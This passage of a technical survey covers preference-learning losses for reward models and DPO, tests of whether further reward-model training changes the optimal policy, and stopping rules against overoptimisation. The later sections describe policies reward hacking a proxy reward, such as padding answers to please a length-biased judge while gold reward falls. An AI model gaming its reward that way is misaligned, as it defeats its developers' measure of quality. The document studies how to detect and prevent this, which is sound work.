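For a pair with a single label, the outcome depends on the shape of the loss at large gaps. If the loss keeps falling towards zero, as in the first three rows, no finite gap minimises it. If it becomes flat, the gap stops growing, and if it rises again, training pulls the gap back to a finite value. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang et al., 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses, each defined by a convex function whose shape determines how the loss regularises the policy. In the paper's controlled comparison, different functions reached similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance, though sometimes at different hyperparameter settings. Retuning β may therefore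 provide some of the benefit of a new loss.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the predicted probability towards 1 − ε instead of 1:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − (1 − ε)

The label-smoothed loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, which gives a gap Δ of log((1 − ε)/ε). This is log 9, or 2.20, for ε = 0.1 and 4.60 for ε = 0.01. The loss treats every one-sided pair as if a share ε of annotators had disagreed. At a gap of 10, smoothing with ε = 0.1 pulls the gap back about 2,200 times as strongly as the plain loss would widen it.

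When annotators disagree, smoothing makes the gap too small. If 90 per cent prefer the first response, the average smoothed label is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and the gap that minimizes the loss falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

Smoothing also sets the same limit on the gap whether a pair has one label or a thousand unanimous ones. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, it would reduce the gap from the single mistaken label from infinity to 2.20, but the wrong option would still rank first. Iterative data smoothing avoids this because it changes the labels most where there are few comparisons.

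The evidence for plain label smoothing is weak. In Xie and colleagues' NormBT experiments, label smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss on reward-model benchmarks. For policies, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, compare DPO with a method whose loss they write as label-smoothed DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smoothed method's length-corrected win rate was 47.8 per cent with Llama-3-8B, against 46.8 for DPO, and 23.7 per cent with Mistral-7B, against 22.5. These differences are within the benchmark's sampling error. On Arena-Hard, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, the smoothed method scored 1.7 points higher than DPO with Llama and 0.8 points lower with Mistral.

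### Target margins

A target margin μ changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − μ) and the weight to σ(μ − Δ). This shifts the weight curve right by μ, so a pair with a margin of 1 and a gap of 6 has the same weight as an ordinary pair with a gap of 5. At large gaps, the margin multiplies the weight by about exp(μ), as a higher learning rate would. Under the growth law for a single pair, the late gap becomes roughly μ + log t. At t = 10,000, a margin of 1 gives a gap of 10.2 instead of 9.2, and the gap is still growing, so the margin delays saturation but does not limit the gap.

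If annotators disagree, a finite gap minimises the loss, but the margin makes that gap too large. When 90 per cent of annotators prefer the first response, a margin of 1 raises the gap from 2.20 to 3.10, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 96 per cent.

A fixed margin treats easy and hard pairs alike. In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) aim to give larger margins to pairs that are hard for the reward model to separate. Within each batch, they assign a cost to every combination of a preferred and a rejected response. The cost is high when the model's internal states for the two responses are similar or the score gap is small. Optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost, then matches the preferred responses to the rejected ones, and each preferred response's share of the total cost becomes its margin.

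With the equal weights in the published formula, that share cannot exceed 1 divided by the batch size. In a batch of 32, the margin would be at most 0.03, which would raise a tied pair's weight only from 0.500 to 0.508. Either the code scales the margins differently or something else produces the gains.

APLOT's gains were large in the first experiment, which used gemma-2b-it as the base model and 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. It averaged 74.1 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for the plain loss, 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1 and 61.1 for label smoothing. But Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. In the NormBT experiments, the same base model reached 72.3 per cent with the plain loss, though with twice as many comparisons. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, APLOT scored 92.1 per cent, only 0.3 points above a published Bradley-Terry model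 of the same size.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the gold score of the responses APLOT chose kept rising as n grew, while the scores for several baselines levelled off or declined. A policy trained with PPO against APLOT's scores averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, up from 55.7 before training. A policy trained against a public Skywork reward model averaged 56.9.

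Sun and colleagues' own method, γ-PO, instead gives larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates widely, because its developers regard narrow gaps as a sign of ambiguous labels. Adding it to SimPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.1 to 39.0 per cent, but the uncorrected rate only from 33.3 to 34.3. Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.7 to 22.9 per cent.

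Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Their proof equates the values of the two losses, but training depends on their slopes. A larger margin strengthens the push to widen the gap, while more smoothing weakens it. Whether APLOT's rule or γ-PO's works better probably depends on whether the labels on close pairs mostly reflect real differences in quality or are arbitrary.

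### Weights taken from a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains an ordinary reward model on the comparisons, then uses its score gap h for each pair to weight that pair's DPO loss by

σ(c · h) / σ(h)

The coefficient c is above 1 when h is small and below 1 when h is large. If each pair had many labels, distributed as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the best DPO score gap would be c · h. The policy would learn wider gaps than the reward model's on close pairs and narrower ones on easy pairs. With only one label per pair, the weight multiplies the pair's loss by a constant, which changes how fast the gap grows, but the best gap is still infinite.

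When the reward model agrees with the label, the weight is always between 0.5 and 2, so the adjustment is mild. The adjustment is much stronger when the reward model slightly disagrees. With c = 4, a pair with h = 1 has a weight of 1.34, and a pair with h = −1 has a weight of 0.07. Labels that the reward model strongly contradicts keep a weight of 1, because the formula would otherwise give them enormous weights.

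Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries and had a language model judge the results on 1,000 held-out prompts. Rho counted a win only if the judge preferred the same summary in both orders. Across sampling temperatures, the win rate of Rho's method against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch and filters the pairs, the difference was 2 to 11 points.

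An ablation measured the net win rate of partial versions against the untuned model. Reweighting only the close pairs gave 80 to 83 points, reweighting only the easy pairs gave 48 to 52, and plain DPO gave 42 to 45. Most of the improvement therefore came from the close pairs. But reweighting them also nearly discards the labels that the reward model slightly contradicts, so the ablation does not separate the effect of a stronger signal from the effect of ignoring doubtful labels.

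### Ranking comparisons by strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank whole comparisons by the strength of the preference, judged from evidence such as how many annotators agreed. They then apply the Plackett-Luce loss to the score gaps. Every ranking ends with an extra item whose score is fixed at 0, which pushes each gap to be positive. For two comparisons, the first with the stronger preference, the loss is

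L = −log [exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1)] − log σ(Δ₂)

With a single comparison, only the last kind of term remains, which is the Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose both gaps are 5. The Bradley-Terry loss would widen each with a push of only 0.0067. The ResponseRank loss widens the first with a push of 0.50 and narrows the second with a push of 0.49, because the equal gaps do not yet reflect that the first preference is stronger. Once the gaps are 10 and 5, both pushes are below 0.01. The method can thus restore a strong signal to saturated pairs, but it does not cap the gaps, since the loss keeps falling if both gaps and the difference between them grow.

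The language experiments used 30 random seeds and MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison. Ranking by annotator agreement improved accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry, and matched the Bradley-Terry result with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. Ranking by annotators' stated preference strength, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response times, which tend to be shorter for stronger preferences, did poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because MultiPref's annotators also had to fill in ratings and reasons.

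Random strength rankings also beat three epochs of Bradley-Terry training on MultiPref's own test set, though not on RewardBench 2. Part of the in-domain gain therefore comes from regularisation that does not depend on information about strength. The researchers trained policies only on four small control tasks, such as simulated walking. The policies generally improved, but many of the differences were within the confidence intervals.

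### Losses with a built-in doubt

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model to output a Beta distribution over the probability that annotators prefer the first response. The distribution has mean σ(Δ), and a second output controls its concentration. The loss is lower when the distribution makes the observed label more likely, and it includes a penalty of λ times the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform distribution.

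They prove that this loss has a single best solution with a finite gap. With a uniform prior, the solution is the distribution Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1), which is what Bayes' rule gives after 1/λ observations of the same label. The odds in favour of the preferred response are then 1 + 1/λ to 1, so

Δ = log(1 + 1/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the optimal gap is 2.40, close to the optimum for label smoothing with ε = 0.1. When the gap exceeds 2.40, the pull back towards the optimum grows roughly as exp(Δ) if the concentration stays fixed, whereas the pull from label smoothing never exceeds ε.

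The reward model also receives example comparisons before it scores a new response, so users can steer it without retraining. One version of the loss divides λ by the number of examples, which raises the best gap to 5.1 for 16 examples. In an ablation, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on a growing share of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices followed. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model given the same examples and 0.25 for the Beta loss without the KL term. Adding the KL term reduced the error to 0.14 with a fixed weight and 0.10 with the weight divided by the number of examples, so the gain came from the penalty rather than from the Beta distribution alone.

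They then used the scores to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 37.2 per cent to 53.8 with λ = 0.1 and to 50.2 with λ = 0.5. Training with a Bradley-Terry reward model gave 51.4, and training with a program that checked the answers gave 50.4. The Bradley-Terry model had a different base model and saw no example solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the finite gap.

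Wu and colleagues build doubt into the Plackett-Luce loss by mixing the observed ranking with the worst possible one:

L = (1 − ρ) · L(observed ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking)

The worst ranking is the one with the highest loss under the current scores. K responses have K! possible rankings, but Wu and colleagues prove that the worst one lists the responses from lowest score to highest.

When the model orders two responses correctly, this loss is identical to label smoothing with ε = ρ, so the best gap is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.94 for ρ = 0.05. When the model orders them incorrectly, the observed ranking is already the one with the highest loss, and the loss reduces to the ordinary one. Unlike label smoothing, it therefore keeps the full gradient on pairs the model still gets wrong.

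In their main offline test, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback lists of four responses, using DPO-style scores. They corrupted 40 or 100 per cent of the training rankings by swapping the two closest neighbours or by moving a worse response to the top. On clean held-out rankings, ρ = 0.05 gave a higher Kendall's τ than the plain loss in all eight corrupted settings, but ρ = 0.10 did so in only one. The largest gain, from 0.103 to 0.146, was for the 8-billion-parameter model when every training list had the wrong response at the top. With clean labels, ρ = 0.05 lowered τ from 0.288 to 0.276 for the small model and from 0.362 to 0.347 for the large one.

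A second test trained policies on their own responses, ranked by a frozen reward model. With the plain loss on lists of four responses, GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 23.8 per cent of cases. This rose to 28.9 per cent with ρ = 0.05 and 25.8 per cent with ρ = 0.10. The best value for the smaller policy was 0.02, so a developer would have to tune ρ.

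### Cutting off easy pairs

A hard cutoff sets a pair's update to zero once the pair is easy enough. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) describes one such loss, which subtracts a small constant from the DPO loss on each pair and replaces any negative result with zero. It also includes a little label smoothing. After three epochs of training with this loss, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a win rate of 31.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.4 per cent for ordinary DPO and 32.9 per cent for the untuned model.

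One explanation is that the discarded pairs still carried useful signal. The result is weak evidence for this, because each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. DPO with a hinge loss, which also excludes easy pairs, reached 34.6 per cent. For another method, which handles the preferred and rejected responses separately, a hinge loss raised the win rate from 34.0 to 36.0 per cent.

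The timing of the cutoff may explain the difference. Yao and colleagues report that with β = 0.1, log-ratios in their hinge loss rarely reached the margin, so the cutoff seldom applied. With β at 1 or more, the cutoff came after only a few iterations, and training stalled for lack of gradient. A smooth version, whose gradient shrinks without reaching zero, did no better than the original method, at 34.1 per cent.

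### The cost when labels are wrong

The size of a gap does not indicate whether the label is right, so any loss that strengthens the push on fitted pairs also strengthens it on mislabelled pairs that the model has fitted. For example, if the model has fitted a wrong label with a gap of 2, a target margin of 1 raises the push from 0.119 to 0.269, while label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it to 0.019.

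The losses differ even more before the model has fitted the mistake. Suppose the model ranks a mislabelled pair correctly by 5 points, so the gap is −5 according to the label. The push towards the wrong order is 0.89 with label smoothing, about 1 with the logistic, hinge and target-margin losses, 11 with the squared loss and 148 with the exponential loss. The exponential loss is therefore a poor choice for noisy data, even though its tail matches that of the logistic loss.

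How much harm this does depends on the run. When Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20 per cent of 20,000 Skywork comparisons, a fixed margin of 1 did not reduce accuracy. Average accuracy on three test sets was 72.4 per cent with the plain loss, 72.8 with label smoothing, 74.0 with the fixed margin and 76.2 with APLOT. Ranking by annotator agreement should carry less risk than a uniform margin, because it requires the widest gaps where several annotators gave the same answer and a mistake is less likely.

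### Benchmark accuracy and trained policies

Razin and colleagues showed experimentally that better benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. The table therefore separates evidence about benchmark accuracy from evidence about policy quality for each method.

| Method | Best gap for a one-sided pair | Tests of ranking | Tests of a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APLOT | infinite | RewardBench, RM-Bench and others | PPO policy on nine benchmarks |
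| γ-PO | infinite | none reported here | 7- to 9-billion-parameter policies, GPT-4 as judge |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | infinite | none reported here | 7-billion-parameter policy, language model as judge |
| ResponseRank | infinite | MultiPref and RewardBench 2 | small control tasks only |
| Bayesian reward model | log(1 + 1/λ) | RM-Bench and steering tests | mathematics policy on MATH500 |
| Robust Plackett-Luce | log((1 − ρ)/ρ) | Kendall's τ on clean rankings | policies trained on their own responses, GPT-4 as judge |

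For language models, the only evidence for ResponseRank and NormBT is therefore benchmark accuracy. APLOT and the Bayesian reward model have policy results, but each was compared with a reward model from a separate project that differed in more than its loss.

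## Tests for whether more training would change the policy

A flat loss curve does not establish whether a policy trained on scores from a later reward-model checkpoint would differ from one trained on the current scores. The usual measurements on the reward model can all stay constant while the best policy changes, so the developer also needs a test on the policy's own responses. That test can detect a change in the policy, but judging whether the policy is good requires a gold reward.

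### Loss, gradient, likelihood and accuracy

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) gives a rule for stopping reward-model training when the loss plateaus. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, trains agents on simulated tasks such as walking or landing a spacecraft, and its reward-model loss extends Plackett-Luce to partial rankings. In each of eight rounds, LEOPARD trains the reward model and then the agent. It stops training the reward model when the loss has changed by less than 10 per cent for three steps in a row, or after 256 passes through the smallest data source, though it rarely reaches that limit. A fixed number of steps would not suit LEOPARD because the mix of demonstrations and comparisons changes from round to round, and the reward model fits demonstrations much faster than comparisons.

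How much the loss changes at each step depends on the learning rate as well as on how much remains to be learned. Suppose plain gradient descent trains on a single pair, and the only parameter is the score gap, which starts at zero. With a learning rate of 1, the rule ends training after 12 steps, at a gap of 2.44. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by only about 3.5 per cent in each of the first three steps, so the rule ends training at a gap of 0.15, with the loss still at 0.62. LEOPARD uses a variant of Adam and noisy batches, so its numbers would differ, but smaller steps would still make a model look converged sooner.

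Stopping early does LEOPARD little harm, because the next round brings new comparisons and more reward-model training. A developer who trains a reward model once and then freezes it risks more by stopping early. There is also little evidence for the rule. Brown and colleagues ran a rival method with a dynamic stopping condition and with fixed numbers of epochs from one to eight. When trained on comparisons and demonstrations, the dynamic version earned a true reward of −1,130 on a four-legged walking task, while the fixed versions scored between −300 and 150. On the landing task it scored −684, slightly better than the best fixed version's −813.

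Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss uses the scores without rescaling and totals at most ε over all comparisons, then every ranked pair has a score gap above −log(e^ε − 1). For ε = log 2 this bound is zero, so every pair is in the right order. But training charts usually show the average loss, and with 80,000 comparisons the average would have to be below 0.000009 for the total to be below log 2. With an average of 0.001, the model could still rank 15 pairs wrongly by 5 points each. The theorem also sets no upper limit on the gaps. A total loss below 0.01 guarantees that every gap exceeds 4.6, but a gap could be 5 or 50.

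The gradient norm, the length of the gradient over all the network's parameters, can be small because the pairs are saturated, because gradients from different pairs cancel, or because the network barely separates the responses. Recording each pair's weight σ(−Δ) helps to tell these cases apart, since only saturation makes the individual weights small. Whatever the cause, a small norm does not limit how far the scores will move under Adam, because Adam rescales its steps.

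Held-out likelihood, the probability that the model gives to labels it did not train on, depends on the size of the gaps, but is least sensitive to it near its best value. In the earlier example with 90 per cent held-out accuracy, the average loss is lowest, at 0.325, when every gap is 2.2. Widening every gap to 2.7 raises the loss by only 0.01, half the standard error of the average over 1,000 pairs. With β = 0.1, the same change multiplies the best policy's odds of giving the higher-scored response in a pair rather than the other by e⁵, or about 148.

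Ranking accuracy does not depend on the size of the gaps, and it can stay constant while the rankings change. Two checkpoints that each rank 75 per cent of pairs correctly could disagree on half of the pairs if their mistakes do not overlap. Comparing the checkpoints pair by pair would reveal this. All four measurements are also limited because developers normally take them on responses that annotators have already compared, and the policy may now write something quite different.

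### Comparing the best policies for two checkpoints

Let r_old and r_new be the scores from an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same reward model, and let D(y) = r_new(y) − r_old(y) be the change in the score of response y. Write π_old and π_new for the best policies under the two sets of scores, with the same β and the same reference policy. Dividing one exponential formula by the other gives

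π_new(y) = π_old(y) · exp(D(y)/β) / E_old[exp(D/β)]

where E_old is the average over responses drawn from π_old. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of π_old(y)/π_new(y) and averaging it over the same responses gives

KL(old ‖ new) = log E_old[exp(D/β)] − E_old[D/β]

The right-hand side needs only samples and two sets of scores, so a developer can estimate how far the best policy has moved without training a policy on the new scores. If the later checkpoint adds the same constant to every score for a prompt, both terms rise by the same amount and the result does not change.

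When D varies little compared with β, expanding the exponential gives a simpler form:

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ Var(D) / (2β²)

This is exact if D is normally distributed. Hoeffding's lemma also gives an upper limit of R²/(8β²) on the KL divergence, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of D over all possible responses.

With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.05 in D across the policy's responses gives a KL divergence of about 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125 nats, and a standard deviation of 0.01 gives about 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can change by at most √(KL/2). The share of answers that contain a list, for example, could change by up to 25 percentage points in the first case and up to 5 in the second. The training loss would barely change in either case. A pair whose gap grows from 5 to 5.05 lowers its loss by about 0.0003.

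In the three-response sky example with β = 1, doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 moves the best policy by 0.24 nats. The shortcuts give 0.29 (the variance formula) and 0.5 (the upper limit). Doubling again from 10, 5 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0 changes the scores much more but moves the policy by only 0.04 nats, because response A already has 99 per cent probability.

A developer samples many responses to each of several hundred prompts from a policy trained on the earlier scores, scores them with both checkpoints, and computes the formula for each prompt before averaging the results. Pooling responses across prompts would be a mistake because the arbitrary constant in the scores can drift differently for each prompt, and the pooled variance would include that drift. If no trained policy is available, the developer can use samples from the reference policy, weighted by exp(r_old/β).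 When β is small, a few samples get nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

The result also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Under the growth law for a single pair, the gap is roughly log t late in training, so it grows by about 0.01 whenever training time increases by 1 per cent and by about 0.69 whenever it doubles, however long training has already lasted. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints would therefore eventually fall below any threshold, even though the scores never settle. Comparing the latest checkpoint with one from halfway through training is fairer, although a learning rate that falls towards zero will also make late checkpoints look alike.

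### Where the policy test can fail

A sample may miss the responses that matter most. Suppose the old policy produces a certain response once in 10,000 samples, the later checkpoint raises its score by 1.5, and no other score changes. With β = 0.1, the best policy makes that response e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times as likely relative to the others. The true KL divergence is 5.8 nats, but 1,000 samples have a 90 per cent chance of missing the response, which would make the estimate zero.

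The limit R²/(8β²) would rule this out, but only if the developer knows R, the range of D over all responses, including those never sampled. Guaranteeing a limit of 0.005 nats at β = 0.1 requires R to be at most 0.02. If only the scoring vector u has changed between checkpoints, and the network's internal states have length at most H, then R is at most 2H times the length of the change in u. When the whole network has trained, no such simple limit exists. Searching for high-scoring responses, for instance by taking the best of many samples under the new scores, at least makes the test more likely to include the responses that have gained most.

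The formula also compares two ideal policies, and a real run may not get near either. According to Razin and colleagues, a policy whose responses all get similar scores can nearly stop changing while still far from its optimum. The test can also be wrong under GRPO with a separate KL penalty, where doubling every score leaves the updates unchanged but the formula gives a positive KL divergence. For GRPO, it makes more sense to compare the advantages that the two checkpoints produce on the same groups.

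The most direct check is to train a policy briefly on each checkpoint's scores, using several random seeds, and compare the resulting policies. If policies from different checkpoints differ no more than policies from different seeds, the test can't detect an effect of the extra reward-model training. This takes much more compute than scoring samples, so it is best kept for cases where the formula gives a large value or does not apply to the algorithm.

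For best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to each prompt, scores them with both checkpoints, and counts the prompts on which the highest-scoring response changes. If it changes on none of 1,000 prompts, the true share of prompts with a change is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The test must use the same n as the real application, because the top responses in a larger sample tend to have closer scores and swap places more easily.

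With DPO, each checkpoint is already a policy, so there is no separate optimum to infer. Averaging log π_old(y) − log π_new(y) over samples from the earlier checkpoint estimates the KL divergence KL(π_old ‖ π_new). In the driving experiments, a shared hidden-state shift accompanied the collapse, so growth in that shift is another warning sign.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

After freezing the reward model, the developer still has to decide when to stop optimising the policy, because gold reward often rises and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stopping rule can prevent the fall without any measurement of the true reward, if the developer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is.

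A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For a language model answering a single prompt, this is the probability of each response. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so the proxy reward and the true reward each correspond to a direction in the same space. The angle between them measures how much they disagree, and it is zero only if they rank all policies identically.

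An optimiser that follows the proxy first moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. On reaching a face of the solid, the optimiser has to turn and slide along it. The proxy reward still rises, though by less for each unit of distance, and the true reward may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle could be as large as θ, optimisation should stop at the first step for which

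(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction)

This is because a step at an angle φ to the proxy reward raises the proxy by cos φ times as much as a step of the same length directly along it. If the true reward lies at an angle θ from the proxy, on the side opposite the step, then the angle between the step and the true reward is φ + θ. The step lowers the true reward once this angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so implementations of the rule should follow the theorem.

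Suppose the proxy scores three responses 1, 0.8 and 0, while their true rewards are 0.8, 1 and 0. The angle between the two is about 22 degrees. A policy that starts with equal probabilities has a true reward of 0.6. Moving it in the proxy's direction until the third response has zero probability leaves the first two at 0.56 and 0.44, with a true reward of 0.89. After that, the optimiser can only shift probability from the second response to the first, which would lower the true reward to 0.8. The gain in proxy reward per unit of distance is now 19 per cent of its original value. This is below the threshold of sin 22°, or 37 per cent, so the rule stops training while the true reward is 0.89. If the developer had set θ to 5 degrees, the threshold would have been 9 per cent and training would have continued until the true reward fell to 0.8.

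The rule loses reward when the proxy is right. If the true rewards in this example matched the proxy scores, stopping would leave the policy at 0.91 when it could have reached 1. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller for small angles. Overestimating the angle only makes the policy stop sooner, but underestimating it removes the guarantee and can leave the policy as badly off as if it had never stopped early.

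Applying this rule to a language model would require a bound on the angle over all possible responses, which a saturated loss does not supply, as the example with 1,000-word answers showed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. With so many possible responses, the distance between two occupancy measures would also be hard to measure. Multiplying the proxy scores by a constant would still change both sides of the inequality equally, so the growth of scores late in reward-model training does not affect when the rule stops training the policy.

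### Stopping on a win rate

A simpler rule is to stop when a round of training improves the policy too little. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, alternate between training a policy with DPO and retraining the reward model. They save a policy checkpoint every 50 steps and compare its answers on 2,000 fixed prompts with those of the previous iteration's policy. The checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy, unless it wins less than 60 per cent of the time, in which case they stop training and keep the previous policy.

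With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 60 per cent is only 1.1 points. The judge is a bigger concern than chance, because it is the current reward model, which also labelled the pairs that the policy trained on. If that reward model favours length, a policy that has learned to pad its answers would pass easily. The rule can detect that the proxy reward has nearly stopped rising, but not overoptimisation.

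Over two iterations, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 23.1 to 38.4 and then 54.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the method improved the policy, but it hardly tests the stopping rule, because performance was still improving when a further round of training ended. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited iterations may lead to overoptimisation.

### Stopping on an independent evaluation

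The rule in *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ends a training run when the score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. The evaluation can be, for example, a benchmark or a held-out set of human preferences. The rule is meant for cloud platforms, where ending a run that has started to get worse frees its processors for other customers.

They tested the rule in a simulator with 200 training jobs, 80 per cent of them RLHF runs. In about 60 per cent of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then declined, as it would under reward hacking. In the other RLHF runs, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The table compares the rule's precision and recall with those of two alternatives, in per cent. Precision is the share of stopped runs that had reward hacking, and recall is the share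 of runs with reward hacking that were stopped.

| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive evaluation declines | 98.3 | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| Loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints | 57.0 | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% of its length | 57.1 | 100 | 64.5 |

The false-positive rates seem to include jobs that were not RLHF, since the last rule stops every healthy RLHF run and would otherwise have a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the evaluation rule's rate would be a little over 2 per cent.

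The plateau rule has no better precision than stopping every RLHF run. Zhang and colleagues built this result into the simulator by drawing the point where the loss flattens from the same range for hacking and healthy runs. The comparison illustrates why a flat loss cannot identify a bad policy, but it is not evidence about real loss curves.

The 98 per cent precision also depends on how noisy the simulated evaluation scores are. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 in each score, precision fell to 91 per cent and recall to 89 per cent; at 0.12, they were 81 and 70 per cent. Real runs can also level off without declining. If the true quality is constant and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of falling twice in a row, and the chance of a false alarm over six evaluations is about 52 per cent. Stopping such a run does little harm, since the best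 checkpoint is kept, but it would be wrong to conclude that the policy was hacking its reward.

More frequent evaluation saves much more computing time. Evaluating after every 5 per cent of training saved 24 per cent of the planned computing time, compared with 10 per cent at the default interval of 15 per cent and less than 1 per cent at an interval of 30 per cent. With long intervals, a run that peaks late finishes before two declines can occur. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing step is a test on records of real training runs.

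Some evidence from real training supports a related idea. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. According to GPT-4's judgements on two datasets, this improved the policy substantially and worked better than a KL penalty. GPT-4 also identified hacked responses for the paper, so its preferences may have influenced both the detector's validation and the final result.

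### Stopping the collection of comparisons

A developer must also decide when to stop asking annotators for labels. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) studies this for robots that learn what a person wants by showing them pairs of movements and asking which one they prefer. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after every answer.

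The value of a question is its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true weights were known. If two movements are equally good under every plausible set of weights, both answers are equally likely and the gain is zero. If half of the plausible weights make one answer almost certain and the other half make the opposite answer almost certain, the gain is close to one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. The designer also has to express the burden of each question in bits.

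Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop asking if and only if every available question's expected information gain is less than its cost. The robot only has to look one question ahead, because earlier answers can only reduce the expected information from later ones. If the best available question has a negative value (gain minus cost), a series of k questions is worth at most k times that value, which is also negative. In simulations with 100 artificial users in each of four environments, the robot stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. The users answered according to the model that the robot assumed, so the simulations do not test the rule on people who answer differently.

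This information-gain rule and saturation can lead to opposite decisions about collecting more labels. When a reward model scores two responses 10 apart, it predicts which one will be preferred with near certainty, so another label appears to add almost no information. But a single network has one set of scores, not a distribution over possible scores, and it may be just as confident about a kind of response that annotators have never compared. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option example, one label was enough to drive a gap towards infinity, while a distribution over possible scores would still have been wide. Information gain can therefore justify ending data collection only if the developer has a credible estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, which a flat training loss does not provide. One way to get such an estimate is to train several models on different samples of the data.

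### A procedure

These tests are best run in order of cost, because a cheap one can sometimes make an expensive one unnecessary.

1. Record the training loss and the weight of each pair. If the loss is flat and nearly all the weights are small, the comparisons are saturated, and further training will barely lower the loss. The scores may still be growing. If a few pairs have large weights, check their labels before training further.

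2. Compare the latest checkpoint with one from halfway through training on held-out comparisons. Rescale the earlier scores by the single factor that best matches the later ones. If the remaining differences are small, the checkpoints differ mainly in scale on those responses, and adjusting β would have much the same effect on the best policy as more training.

3. Apply the KL formula to responses from the current policy, or count changed winners for best-of-n. A small result justifies saying that extra reward-model training has barely changed the best policy on the kinds of response sampled. A large result means that the optimum has moved, though not that it has improved.

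4. If the result is large or the algorithm standardises its rewards, train short policy runs on both checkpoints with several seeds. Differences no larger than those between seeds justify keeping the earlier checkpoint for runs of that length. They do not show what a longer run would do.

5. While training the policy, evaluate it regularly with a gold reward that had no part in training. Keep the best checkpoint, and stop after repeated declines that are larger than the noise. Only this step supports a claim that the policy is good, and the claim is only as reliable as the evaluation.

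6. If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward rises, collect comparisons between responses that the policy now writes, then retrain the reward model. Continue until new labels are no longer worth their cost. More training on the old comparisons would not be a reasonable response to this result, even if their loss could still fall.
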